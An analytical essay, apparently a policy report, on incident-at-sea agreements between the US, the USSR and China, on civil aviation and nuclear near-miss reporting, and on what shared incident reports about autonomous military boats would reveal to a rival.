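Individual episodes are better evidence than the totals. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean, and Pedrozo finds no serious incident between them. In September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down KAL 007, a South Korean airliner, and the Soviet Navy then harassed the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreck. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure. Admiral Sylvester Foley, the commander of the U.S. Pacific Fleet, summed up the message as "Cut it out" and said the Soviets complied.

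John Lehman, then the US navy secretary, said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next yearly meeting and it stopped. He said the Soviets, in turn, objected to how American fighters closed in on their bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures. These are participants praising their own work, and protests did not always bring quick results, as in the *Harlan County* case. Still, the bomber example is easier to believe because it is specific and involves a concession by Lehman's own side.

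Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University who used the American negotiating records, is more sceptical. He argues that both governments mainly wanted to reduce incidents in ways that suited their other strategic aims, and that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing it. That may well be true, but it is a weak objection if the agreement was only meant to prevent collisions.

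### Why the navies kept using it

Winkler's main explanation is that naval officers dealt directly with their counterparts in the other navy. The dissertation concludes that this channel did more to change behaviour than ordinary diplomacy, which had produced mixed results after the air incidents of the 1940s and 1950s. An admiral who hears that a destroyer crossed a carrier's bow during landings understands the danger without explanation and has the authority to act.

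The officers also kept their discussions confidential. In a December 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler writes that the American naval staff stamped papers for the yearly meetings "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY". At one meeting in the mid-1980s, a Soviet admiral admitted that a Soviet pilot had broken the agreement and said the pilot would be punished. Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who took part in two of the reviews, called this unheard of in arms control talks. It is the clearest case in these accounts of a navy admitting a violation, but the admiral did so in a closed room, after the Americans already knew what had happened, and he put the blame on one pilot.

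The Soviet Navy had another reason to value the meetings. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, thought the Americans saw the agreement as technical, while the Soviet Navy felt it set them apart from the other Soviet services because they dealt with the US Navy one to one. Pedrozo makes the same point. The two fleets were roughly equal, with the Americans ahead in carriers and technology and the Soviets far ahead in submarines and cruisers. Each could retaliate in kind, and both wanted to sail freely worldwide.

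Finally, the agreement did not require either side to give up ships or weapons, or to stay out of any part of the sea. Lacy (1991), in *Within and Beyond Naval Confidence-Building*, shows how much this mattered to Washington. The United States had itself proposed the 1972 agreement, but from 1986 the Soviet Union proposed limits on exercises, zones closed to submarine hunters and bans on operating in major shipping lanes, and the United States refused nearly all of them.

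According to Winkler, the two sides met every year, even when they had suspended all their other military contacts, apart from a six-month delay in 1985. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger postponed that meeting after the killing of an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, in East Germany. Other countries evidently liked the model, because eleven more NATO members signed similar agreements with Moscow, most between 1986 and 1991, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

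### Where it failed

On 12 February 1988 two Soviet warships rammed the cruiser USS *Yorktown* and the destroyer USS *Caron* in the Black Sea, off Crimea. The American ships were deliberately exercising "innocent passage", the right of foreign ships to cross a country's territorial waters without threatening it, in waters where Moscow did not accept that they had this right. The Soviet foreign ministry had sent a diplomatic protest when the two ships made a similar trip two years earlier (Hampton Roads Naval Museum, 2018), but it evidently didn't dissuade Washington.

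The agreement helped little because it covered only the high seas. In disputed coastal waters the rules were unclear, according to an Air University review of Winkler's book. The two governments later negotiated a common reading of the law on innocent passage. But a clearer rule might not have prevented the collision, because both captains were doing what their governments wanted. When a government has ordered dangerous conduct, a report of that conduct provides no new information.

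Russian pilots have continued to make close passes in recent years. In April 2016, Russian attack aircraft flew so low past the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic that they left wakes in the water. An American official put the closest pass at about 30 feet, Stars and Stripes (2016) reported. The two countries reaffirmed the agreement that June, but in November 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea. The navies still held their yearly meeting in most of these years, but the talks no longer reliably stopped the conduct they complained about. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) describes the May 2021 meeting as a professional discussion.

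### The arrangements with China

The United States and China have most of the same arrangements as the 1972 agreement. In January 1998 their defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up yearly, confidential talks on safety at sea. The Americans kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title because it sounded like the Cold War. A multilateral code provided ship-to-ship signals from 2000, and 21 Pacific navies reconfirmed it in 2014. In November 2014 the two defence ministers signed a memorandum with rules for encounters between ships, and an annex covering aircraft encounters followed in 2015.

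| | United States and Soviet Union | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Signed on behalf of | The two governments | The two defence ministries |
| Rules of conduct | In the 1972 agreement | In annexes of 2014 and 2015 |
| Signals | Worked out by the two navies in the first year | From a voluntary multilateral code |
| Review of incidents | Yearly, navy to navy | Yearly, between defence officials |
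| Interruptions before 1991 or since 1998 | One six-month delay, in 1985 | Several, at Beijing's decision |

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about seventy miles off Hainan island. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea. The damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan, where China held its crew for eleven days. By American accounts, Chinese officials did not take calls from American officials in the first hours. The two sides did not discuss the collision under the 1998 agreement until September, at a special meeting in Guam. By then they had little to learn from each other. The United States said the flight was lawful and the interception unsafe, while China said such flights threatened its security wherever the aircraft had been.

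Something similar happened in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. The Pentagon said it asked for a call between the two defence ministers the same day and that Beijing declined. China's defence ministry replied that the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for one. Beijing had already cancelled talks under the 1998 agreement in August 2022 over House speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In November 2023, President Xi Jinping agreed to reopen the military channels.

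Winkler offers several reasons why similar arrangements between the United States and China have worked less well. An agreement signed by a ministry seems to carry less weight in the Chinese system than one signed by the government, so the leadership can order the ministry to break off contact, usually over Taiwan. The two countries also disagree about the law in the waters where they meet, since China claims more control over its 200-mile economic zone than the United States accepts. Finally, they no longer keep incidents quiet. Each side now publishes video of the other's bad flying, and Winkler doubts that a Chinese admiral would admit to a pilot's mistake after that.

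Pedrozo, who advised the Americans during the 1998 negotiations, argued in 2012 against giving China an agreement on the Soviet model. One reason was that China's navy was too weak to deserve equal treatment, which is less convincing now that it has more ships than the American navy. Another reason, which still holds, was that a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover vessels outside the Chinese navy, which were responsible for much of the harassment. For example, two of the five Chinese ships that obstructed the surveillance ship USNS *Impeccable* in March 2009 were cargo ships, which tried to snag its towed sonar cable and then stopped in front of it.

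A deeper difficulty is that China may not want these encounters to feel safe. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) suggests that China treats military contacts as a reward for good American behaviour rather than as a tool for when relations are bad. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, argues that Chinese officials deliberately make encounters feel risky to discourage American operations nearby. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead US forces in the region, similarly said that Chinese crews were following orders to be more aggressive. These are all American interpretations of Chinese motives. If they are right, China benefits when American commanders are unsure what a Chinese craft will do next, and it would lose some of that benefit by promptly explaining that a craft had only malfunctioned.

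### What changes when nobody is aboard

The 1972 agreement dealt with encounters that both sides had seen. Suppose the uncrewed boat that State A keeps near the disputed reef cuts across the bow of one of State B's patrol vessels. B can photograph the boat and give the pictures to A's attaché, and A can compare them with the boat's logs. B's complaint reveals little, because A already knows that both craft were there. Some complaints would reveal more. The 2022 US Navy message mentions a simulated attack from beyond visual range as a breach that might go unreported, and reporting one would hint at what the victim's sensors can detect.

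This procedure would work fairly well if A's boat opened fire on B's vessel, because B would complain and A would have to answer. It would do nothing about a near miss that B never noticed. A would have to report it unprompted, and there is little public evidence that the American and Soviet navies did that. The agreement did not cover accidents within a single force.

In one respect, AI failures suit this kind of channel better than the old harassment did. Complaining about the 1988 ramming was futile because it was policy, whereas a classifier's misfire is unintended and A presumably wants it fixed as much as B does. But A can't fix it with an order, as the Soviet Navy did in 1983 when an admiral could tell captains to stop and they did. Software that mistakes patrol vessels for attack craft will keep doing so until engineers find out why, which may take months.

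A could, however, order its boats to stay farther away in the meantime. That makes the old dispute about fixed distances more important. The US Navy preferred general rules, and a human pilot can interpret an instruction to approach with caution. But a programmer has to turn "caution" into numbers, and B won't know which numbers A chose. A can program a fixed distance directly, and B can measure it by radar. Writing about crewed aircraft in 2018, Moss already thought the time for fixed distances might have come.

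The agreement also assumed that each craft had a commander whom the other side could signal and someone could later question. This assumption is reflected in its definitions, under which an aircraft is manned and a warship has a commissioned officer in command and a crew under naval discipline.

On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter harassed an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large remotely piloted drone, over the Black Sea. The fighter dumped fuel, flew in front of the drone and then struck it, and the drone crashed. Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, points out that the fighter's behaviour would have broken the agreement if the Reaper had carried a crew. Because the Reaper had no crew aboard, Russia could reasonably say that the agreement did not apply.

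Moscow denied that its fighter had touched the drone. Two days later the Americans released video from the Reaper's camera, which showed the fighter closing in and, after a break in the picture, a bent propeller blade. An uncrewed craft can therefore still provide evidence, and one that records everything may provide better evidence than a frightened lookout. It was harder to establish whether the pilot hit the drone deliberately or misjudged the pass, but Russian commanders could at least ask the pilot. If an autonomous drone had swerved into a crewed fighter, commanders would have had only the drone's logs, and perhaps no single person would have decided on the manoeuvre.

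According to the 2024 CNAS report, measures such as extending the agreement to drones probably would not have prevented the Reaper collision, because a state that wants to break a rule can still do so. But if drones had been covered, the Americans could have reported a recognised breach to the Russian attaché and raised it at the next annual meeting. Shugart adds that states may be more willing to damage one another's drones because nobody dies, and that this could ease tension in a crisis. A reporting channel would then have to handle more incidents, most of them less serious.

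The US–China arrangements have the same gap. According to Shugart, the 2014 memorandum appears to exclude uncrewed warships. It includes a warning to commanders against pointing lasers at people but no guidance on blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link, either of which might cause a loss of control.

Changing the 1972 agreement's wording could quickly close much of this gap. The UK government (2021) published a protocol in which the UK and Russia updated their own incidents agreement, in part by replacing "non-military ships" with "non-military ships and aircraft" throughout. A similar substitution could extend the 1972 agreement to uncrewed craft. New wording would not be enough to solve the communication problem, however, because an uncrewed vessel may not be able to communicate on the usual radio frequencies, as Shugart notes.

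## How does aviation collect near-miss reports, and what would survive between rival militaries?

The 1972 agreement let each navy complain about what it had seen, but it gave nobody a reason to admit a mistake that the other side had missed. Civil aviation has spent fifty years encouraging people to admit such mistakes. In a typical month, American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers voluntarily submit about ten thousand reports of things that went wrong, often through their own fault. They report partly because the regulator has promised not to punish them and a separate agency keeps their names secret. Rival militaries could copy some of this arrangement, mostly the parts that operate inside their own borders.

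### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport near Washington in cloud and rain. A controller cleared it for the approach when it was 44 nautical miles out, without mentioning a minimum altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet straight away. He saw a minimum of 3,400 feet on his chart but decided it applied to a different route. The aircraft flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard.

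Another crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *CFIT, Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, N54328, Berryville, Virginia* (1974), they too went down to 1,800 feet early, landed normally, and only then worked out how low they had been. Their airline, which NASA later named as United, had begun letting pilots report mistakes anonymously that January and had promised not to punish them, so the crew reported it. The airline spoke to the control tower at Dulles and reminded its own pilots that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own. It made no recommendation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), apparently because the other pilots it consulted had read the chart correctly. No system existed for passing the warning to TWA's pilots.

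The NTSB regretted that the near miss had not led to a wider investigation and warning. Witnesses told its investigators that people kept quiet about hazards because they feared punishment. But better reporting might not have saved Flight 514. TWA and the US Air Force had both already told the FAA that pilots could misunderstand the phrase. The FAA had known about the confusion for several years without clearing it up, and the NTSB listed this failure among the factors behind the crash. A government could ignore a rival's safety report in the same way.

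### How a pilot's report becomes a warning

The FAA launched a reporting programme in the spring of 1975 and agreed that August to let NASA run it. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976. Pilots file most of the reports, but anyone may file, including controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules.

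Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and flies 500 feet too low. Nothing happens, and she doesn't know whether anyone noticed. If she wants protection, she has ten days to send NASA a written account on a form that includes a strip with her name and contact details. An analyst checks whether the account describes a crime or an accident. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with her name attached. Otherwise, the analyst may call her with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to her without keeping a copy.

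NASA then **de-identifies** the report by removing details that show who or which unit was involved. Analysts delete the names of people and companies. They remove dates and times or make them vaguer, according to NASA's *UAS Safety*, a guide for drone operators.

If the FAA hears about the error from someone else, such as a controller, it can still rule that the pilot broke the regulations. But it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she can prove that she filed her report in time. This protection applies only if the mistake was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and if the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years. It still gives her a selfish reason to report before she knows whether she is in trouble.

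The FAA asked NASA to collect near-miss reports because the FAA recognised that people would not trust a scheme run by the agency that punishes pilots, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA. The FAA may not ask who filed a report, and NASA may not tell it. NASA employs retired controllers and mechanics and both active and retired pilots, but bars its analysts from holding ongoing jobs with the FAA or the airlines. The FAA reimburses NASA for running the system, but NASA pays for the director itself to protect the system's independence, according to a NASA presentation (2017). In 2021 the FAA wrote that NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

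When a report points to a fixable hazard, NASA warns the organisation responsible but can't order it to act. NASA calls these warnings alert messages, but they are quite unlike the urgent alerts that one state might send another. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) counts more than 8,150 of these warnings from over 2.3 million reports, or about one for every 280. In February 2026 NASA sent 36, of which 13 concerned airport facilities or procedures. It also puts many de-identified reports in a public database and retells instructive ones in a monthly newsletter. By NASA's account, the reports did much to bring about the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical phases of flight.

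### Why report counts do not measure danger

NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026, fewer than in most recent months. The monthly average rose from about 3,800 in 2007, according to NASA (2008), to 11,000 in 2025, according to AIN (2025), an aviation news service. NASA introduced online filing in October 2007, and organisations can now forward copies from their own reporting systems. These changes probably explain much of the rise, since American flying has not become almost three times as dangerous.

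The number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the share that people report. If 10,000 events occur in a year and people report 20 per cent of them, NASA receives 2,000 reports. If 5,000 occur the next year and people report 60 per cent, NASA receives 3,000, a rise of half even though the number of events has halved. Nobody can calculate the number of events from the number of reports, because nobody knows what share people report.

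A falling count is just as ambiguous. According to AIN, the Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a similar programme, received fewer reports as 2025 went on. The foundation suggested that winter weather had inflated the early figures or that flying had become safer, but warned that employees might have stopped taking part.

NASA does not investigate most of the reports it receives, and people misremember frightening moments. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far they dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. The FAA therefore advises against using the reports to work out trends. They are good for revealing hazards that nobody had thought about, and a single report can be enough to reveal one.

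Rival governments would find it hard not to compare report counts, and the state that tried hardest to report would look the most dangerous. If State A sent State B twelve reports in a year and received two, legislators in B would probably conclude that A's systems were six times worse, even though A's officers may only have been more honest.

### When accidents cross borders

Countries share accident findings under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the annex. Under the current edition, the country where an aircraft crashes investigates. It must promptly notify the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft, and the operator's country, even if some details are missing. Each of those countries may send a representative to take part. If the crash happens on the high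 seas, the country of registration investigates.

The investigation's only purpose is to prevent another accident. The investigating body must be independent of the aviation regulator, and any court or disciplinary case must be separate from the investigation. Investigators may not release cockpit recordings, witness statements or draft reports for other purposes unless a designated authority decides that releasing them is worth the damage to future investigations. Witnesses who expect a prosecutor to read their statements may stop talking, and ICAO has said it protects safety information only to keep that information available. The annex also recommends that states agree on limits to disclosure before they exchange anything, and two defence ministries could copy that recommendation almost word for word.

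After an investigation, the investigating state sends ICAO a standard record. The record gives the class of event, date, place, aircraft model, phase of flight and type of event, according to IFALPA, the international pilots' federation. The same scheme covers near misses. Annex 13 defines a "serious incident" as an event with a high probability of an accident, and notes that it differs from an accident only in the result.

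The annex has led rivals to cooperate. In March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed in southern China, killing all 132 people aboard. American investigators took part because the aircraft was American-made, and the NTSB helped download the cockpit voice recorder at its laboratory in Washington. But three years later China had still not published a final report.

Other investigations have stalled too. In March 2026 ICAO said that states had ended some investigations or transferred them to other bodies, so the final safety report came late or not at all. It was responding to accidents in which someone may have deliberately interfered with the aircraft, but it did not name the accidents. Under guidance that accompanies an amendment applying from November 2028, a state with a conflict of interest could hand the investigation to another state or invite outside observers. ICAO has 193 members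 and decades of practice, but it cannot make a government publish information that the government wants to withhold.

None of this covers armed forces. Article 3 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944) limits the treaty to civil aircraft and classes aircraft in military, customs and police service as "state aircraft". Annex 13 has covered some remotely piloted aircraft since 26 November 2026, but only those with the relevant civil certificate or operating authorisation. If a military drone falls into the sea beside a rival's ship, the annex does not require any notification. Article 3 does require governments to consider the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their own military aircraft, so a failure that endangered an airliner would be harder to treat as a purely military matter.

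### How armed forces investigate themselves

Armed forces also need witnesses to speak frankly, so the US Air Force runs two kinds of investigation. Its *Mishap Investigation Process* explains that a safety board looks for the cause of an accident under **safety privilege**, a rule that prevents testimony and findings from a military safety investigation from being used in discipline or lawsuits or released to the public. Investigators may promise some witnesses confidentiality. If the Air Force also needs a public account or grounds for discipline, it can run a separate accident board alongside the safety board and may release the accident board's findings.

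Civilian investigators work more openly. According to a U.S. Air Force pamphlet for investigators, the NTSB can summon witnesses but can't force them to incriminate themselves, and it puts relevant testimony in the public record.

A rival can already read the public half of the U.S. military's accident reporting. China's navy, for example, can read the American report on the cruiser *Gettysburg*. The privileged half is more likely to contain the candid explanation of why an operator trusted the screen, or which shortcuts the whole unit had been taking. Even Americans in the military safety community are allowed to see that half only if they need it to prevent accidents, and a U.S. Air Force instruction binds everyone who handles such reports.

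An airman who testified under a promise of confidentiality did not agree to have the testimony sent to Beijing. American courts might also question why the government was withholding testimony from a pilot's family after giving it to a foreign rival. It would be safer to write a summary of the lesson that leaves out the testimony, but the rival would then have to trust the summary without seeing the evidence.

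Allies can share more. NATO members have standing agreements on exchanging flight safety information and investigating accidents involving each other's military aircraft. They also fly many of the same aircraft. After an American F-35B fighter crashed in South Carolina in September 2018, investigators suspected a fuel tube. Within two weeks of the crash, the United States and its partners suspended F-35 flights to inspect the tubes. The United States wanted its partners' jets to be able to fly, and those jets had the same part.

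### Nuclear operators on both sides of the Cold War

Nuclear power offers a closer precedent for sharing across a political divide. In 1983, engineers starting up a reactor at Ignalina, in Soviet Lithuania, noticed that inserting its control rods could briefly raise the power instead of lowering it. The designers promised changes but did not make them in time. The operators at Chernobyl, who had the same type of reactor, did not understand the danger when they pressed the shutdown button in April 1986. As with Flight 514, others in the industry had already encountered the hazard.

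In May 1989 nuclear plant operators from both blocs met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), with regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Members report events at their plants, and WANO circulates the reports to other members without publishing them. Teams of engineers from other plants also inspect a member's plant and give its managers a confidential account of its weaknesses.

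The members are the organisations that run power stations, so an engineer can describe a stuck valve without speaking for a government. They also have a strong reason to want each other's plants to be safe. Chernobyl damaged public support for reactors with no connection to the Soviet Union. Italy closed its reactors after Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) shows that operators can learn from each other across a political divide. Western and Soviet reactors had very different designs, but poor maintenance, training and control-room habits can cause problems in any reactor. WANO is weaker evidence about weapons, because it covered civil power stations and left out the reactors that made plutonium for bombs, and its founders met when the Cold War was nearly over. Its secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge its record. The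 company that ran Fukushima was a member when three reactors there melted down in 2011. WANO then broadened its inspections and made them more frequent.

### Who would keep the promises?

NASA can protect a pilot who reports flying too low because American law binds both NASA and the FAA. If the FAA tried to use her report against her, she could cite a federal regulation that forbids it. No court could enforce a similar promise between the United States and China. A neutral state or an international body could receive both sides' reports, but its records would reveal weaknesses in both sides' weapons, so spies would badly want them. The recipient would also need analysts who understood the systems. NASA draws its analysts from retired controllers and pilots, but almost everyone who knows the two rivals' military AI well has worked for one of them.

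Writers on civilian AI have favoured aviation's separation of operator, regulator and investigator. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, takes up a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis that the EU should separate AI incident reporting from liability and create independent investigators. It warns that when one institution holds all three roles, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also cites NASA's system as an example of confidential reporting. Both publications concern governments regulating companies under their authority. In a military channel, each defence ministry would hold all three roles itself, so it would probably suppress reports unless it set up something like a safety board.

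Immunity would also be less reliable between rival states. The FAA can waive a punishment because it is the body that would impose it. If A's boat wounds B's sailors, A fears retaliation, demands for compensation and public humiliation. B could promise in advance to forgive honest errors, but A would be unwise to rely on that promise once B's sailors had been injured.

The American system is less ambitious and gives no protection for accidents. Its rules would exclude the shooting at the reef but cover the cancelled shot, which is the kind of event it is meant to collect. B might find it fairly easy to forgive a near miss that did it no harm. But the FAA also requires the mistake to have been inadvertent, and it can check an account against radar and radio recordings, whereas B would have only A's word about the cancelled shot.

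Each force could still fully protect its own members who report near misses. A could promise its officers that reporting a cancelled shot within ten days would protect their careers, and it would not need B's agreement or knowledge to do so. Without some such promise, A would have few near misses to share.

Public AI incident databases offer no comparable reward. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared two of them, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, and found that anyone could submit a report to either but neither gave people an incentive to do so. In May 2024, AIAAIC held 905 incidents and the AI Incident Database held 657, while NASA now receives several thousand reports a month. The incentive probably explains part of the gap, but aviation is also a huge industry and the databases collect a different kind of material.

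A channel can also exist without anybody using it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of AI governance arrangements, has separate criteria for whether an official channel exists, whether it covers near misses, and whether the authorities have published records of handling specific incidents since 2024. A US–China channel could meet the first criterion the day it was signed and never meet the other two.

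### Why removing names does not hide a boat

De-identification works for pilots because there are so many of them. NASA received 4,695 reports from airline and air-taxi pilots in February 2026. A reader who learns that one pilot descended too early on a night approach is unlikely to work out who it was.

When only two states exchange reports, each knows which state sent a report and may be able to identify the unit too. For example, state A might have twelve uncrewed patrol boats in three squadrons of four. It tells state B that one of them misread a low hull in heavy rain, but leaves out the boat's name, the date and the place. B knows that only one squadron patrols waters that had heavy rain that month, which narrows the search to four boats. B's radar records show that only one of the four was at sea on the rainy nights. B has now identified the boat, and probably the date and place as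 well. A could also leave out the rain and the low hull, but then B would learn only that a classifier had once made a mistake.

Aviation has faced a mild version of this trade-off. According to the FAA, NASA's database left out the make and model of the aircraft until 1995. Omitting them makes an unusual aircraft harder to trace, but it also keeps readers from noticing that several similar reports concern the same type.

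The bigger difficulty is that de-identification hides who sent a report, while a military would mainly need to hide how its system works. A pilot needs to conceal her identity, but she can describe her aircraft freely because its makers have published most of how it works. B has little use for the name of the officer who cancelled the shot. A would want to conceal what its classifier can't recognise and how its crews use it, since an enemy might exploit that, but the report is useful only if it includes those details. Pooling reports from a dozen navies would make it harder to tell which navy had sent one, unless only two or three of them operated that kind of boat.

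### Different models, different mistakes

NASA can leave most reports uninvestigated because it receives enough of them for patterns to emerge. One pilot who complains about a confusing runway sign may just be tired, but nine similar complaints are good evidence that the sign is the problem. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), which compares the AI Incident Database with the FAA's and NASA's collections, is about using software to link new reports with incidents already on file. That helps when reports arrive faster than people can sort them. Two rival militaries might exchange only a dozen reports in a good year, too few to reveal patterns, so the sender would have to investigate each incident properly before sending the report.

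Airlines also learn from each other easily because they share procedures and equipment. The hazard that killed the people on Flight 514 was in an approach chart and a radio phrase, and a one-sentence warning would have applied to every crew flying that approach. Airlines that fly the same type of aircraft can have the same faulty part, as the F-35 operators did.

A and B train their classifiers on different pictures from different cameras, so B's may have no trouble with low hulls in heavy rain. A's report would still give B something to test, and the test would take little time and could reveal a fault without anyone getting shot. A's fix would be harder to pass on, because A may have retrained its classifier on images that it won't share, and B would then have to find its own solution. Military software also changes faster than airliners, which can fly for decades. A report about the version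 that A used in the spring may be out of date by autumn.

Separately built models may have more in common than this suggests. Researchers have known since 2013 that an image altered to fool one classifier will often fool another with a different design or different training data. Rivals may even start from the same model. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a chatbot on Llama, a model that the American company Meta lets anyone download. Both sides' headquarters could end up using a popular model with the same flaw. A warning about the flaw would be most useful if each side knew which models the other was using, but neither is likely to disclose that.

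Rival militaries also lack the common interest of airlines, which compete on fares but all want every aircraft to land safely. A doesn't want B's boats to misfire, but it is happy for them to break down in harbour. It would have no reason to help B with most technical faults, even if the two models were identical.

Lessons about people apply more widely, because any headquarters that uses chatbots and standard report templates could repeat the American mistake over the Chinese ship, whichever model it runs. A warning to label AI-generated claims would be as relevant to B as a warning about the Dulles approach would have been to TWA.

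## What would a report reveal about how a force operates?

Leaving names out of a report does little to protect a weapon when the secret is how the weapon works. Suppose State A investigates the shooting near the reef, in which its uncrewed patrol boat wounded two of State B's sailors, and two months later sends B a full safety report. The invented report below shows how much a useful report would reveal. It contains roughly the entries an engineer would ask for to prevent a repeat.

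| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and place | 02:40 on 9 May, two nautical miles north-east of the reef |
| System | Twelve-metre uncrewed patrol boat with a machine gun and target-recognition software, version 4 |
| Degree of autonomy | The boat steers itself and identifies other vessels. If it identifies an attack craft within 800 metres, it warns an operator ashore and fires after ten seconds unless the operator forbids it |
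| Sensor conditions | Heavy rain and two-metre waves cluttered the radar picture, so the software relied on a thermal camera |
| Error | The software took a patrol vessel approaching bow first for an attack craft. Its training images included very few vessels seen bow first in rain |
| Human intervention | The operator, who was supervising six boats, stopped the gun 41 seconds after the first shot |
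| Repair | New software from 1 September. Until then, no boat will fire in heavy rain without an operator's order |

### What each entry gives away

B already knows the time and place, because its sailors were there, so it learns almost nothing new from the entry. But if the report described a near miss in which B's crew never noticed a gun pointing at them, B would learn from the entry that A keeps armed boats two miles north-east of the reef at that hour. For safety purposes, B's engineers only need to know that it was dark.

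B needs to know what kind of vessel and which sensors A was using to judge whether its own boats might make the same mistake. The software version is more sensitive because every boat that runs it probably has the same flaw. B would therefore learn something about A's whole fleet, whereas it would learn about only one gunner from a report that a human gunner had panicked.

B's navy could learn from the entry on autonomy. Ten seconds is evidently too short for somebody watching several boats, so B might lengthen the delay on its own boats. But the entry also contains A's rules of engagement, the orders on when its forces may shoot. B could keep a vessel 850 metres away all night, or tow something to 790 metres to provoke a shot.

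A might want B to know part of this. In the CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a country could publicly declare that its autonomous craft will shoot back if fired on, so that others know what to avoid. Publishing the 800 metres could protect B's crews in much the same way, but publishing the ten seconds protects nobody and mainly helps an attacker work out how fast to move.

B learns from the reported sensor conditions that it should test its own software in heavy rain, and also that the sensors on A's boats work poorly in those conditions. B could use a weather forecast to predict when that will happen, and spraying water over a vessel's hull might have much the same effect on a thermal camera.

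How dangerous an error is to disclose depends on whether it is a false alarm or a missed threat. The boat mistook a harmless vessel for an attack craft, and B could use that false alarm to waste A's ammunition or stage an embarrassing shooting, but not to sneak up on anyone. If the software had mistaken an attack craft for a fishing boat, the same entry would show B how to launch a surprise attack. Rivals mostly need to hear about false alarms, since those errors get the wrong people shot, so the reports they need most are somewhat less dangerous to send than they look. However, the cause of a false alarm can also point to missed threats. Software trained on few examples of vessels seen bow first in rain may also fail to recognise real attack craft in those conditions, and B's engineers would realise that.

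B would learn from the 41 seconds that one person can't properly supervise six armed boats. It could also roughly estimate how many boats it must approach at once to overwhelm the operator. The US Navy accepted a similar disclosure when it published how long its officers took to react to the friendly fire from the cruiser *Gettysburg*.

Once A has installed the new software, the repair is the safest entry to share and perhaps the most useful. Before 1 September it is the most dangerous, because B knows that until then A's boats can't shoot in heavy rain unless somebody ashore tells them to. Some remedies never become safe to share. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation of the American drone-boat trials published in Dawn, quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, as saying that the Navy will have to adapt its tactics as it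 learns what the boats can and can't do. If A's remedy were to keep its boats in harbour when it rains, B would learn from the report when nobody is watching the reef.

State A could redact the date, the place and the software version without losing much of the lesson, but it would have to leave in the rain, the bow-first view and the ten seconds because the lesson consists of those details. Whoever released them would also need legal authority to declassify them, since giving them to a foreign state without that authority is a serious crime in most countries.

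### How harmless reports add up

Suppose A sends the trimmed version and, over the next year, adds three short reports without dates or places. In one, an operator supervising six boats cancels a shot with two seconds to spare. In another, a boat loses its radio link for forty minutes and keeps following its last instructions. The third describes a steering fault that took A's programmers eleven weeks to fix.

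An officer who checked these four reports one at a time would probably release them all, because none of them contains a plan of attack. But B can combine the lost link with the ten-second rule. If a boat continues under its last instructions when the link fails, and fires unless somebody forbids it, B can remove the human from the decision by jamming the radio. B could then tow an empty dummy towards the boat, film it opening fire and publish the video, or send a dozen dummies to use up the boat's ammunition. The two repairs took about eleven and sixteen weeks, so B can also guess that any new weakness it finds will stay open for about three months.

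Reuters worked in a similar way when it obtained video of the two American drone boats colliding. According to Dawn, the video was verified by two sources and by matching the landscape to terrain imagery, the boat's shape to file pictures and the name GARC-096 to a known type. Procurement records showed that the Navy had committed at least $160 million to the boat's maker, BlackSea, which was building dozens a month. The video alone showed only one boat hitting another, but the added information tells a reader which boat it was, who made it and how fast more are being built. Reuters did this without the satellites and intercepted communications that B's intelligence service would have.

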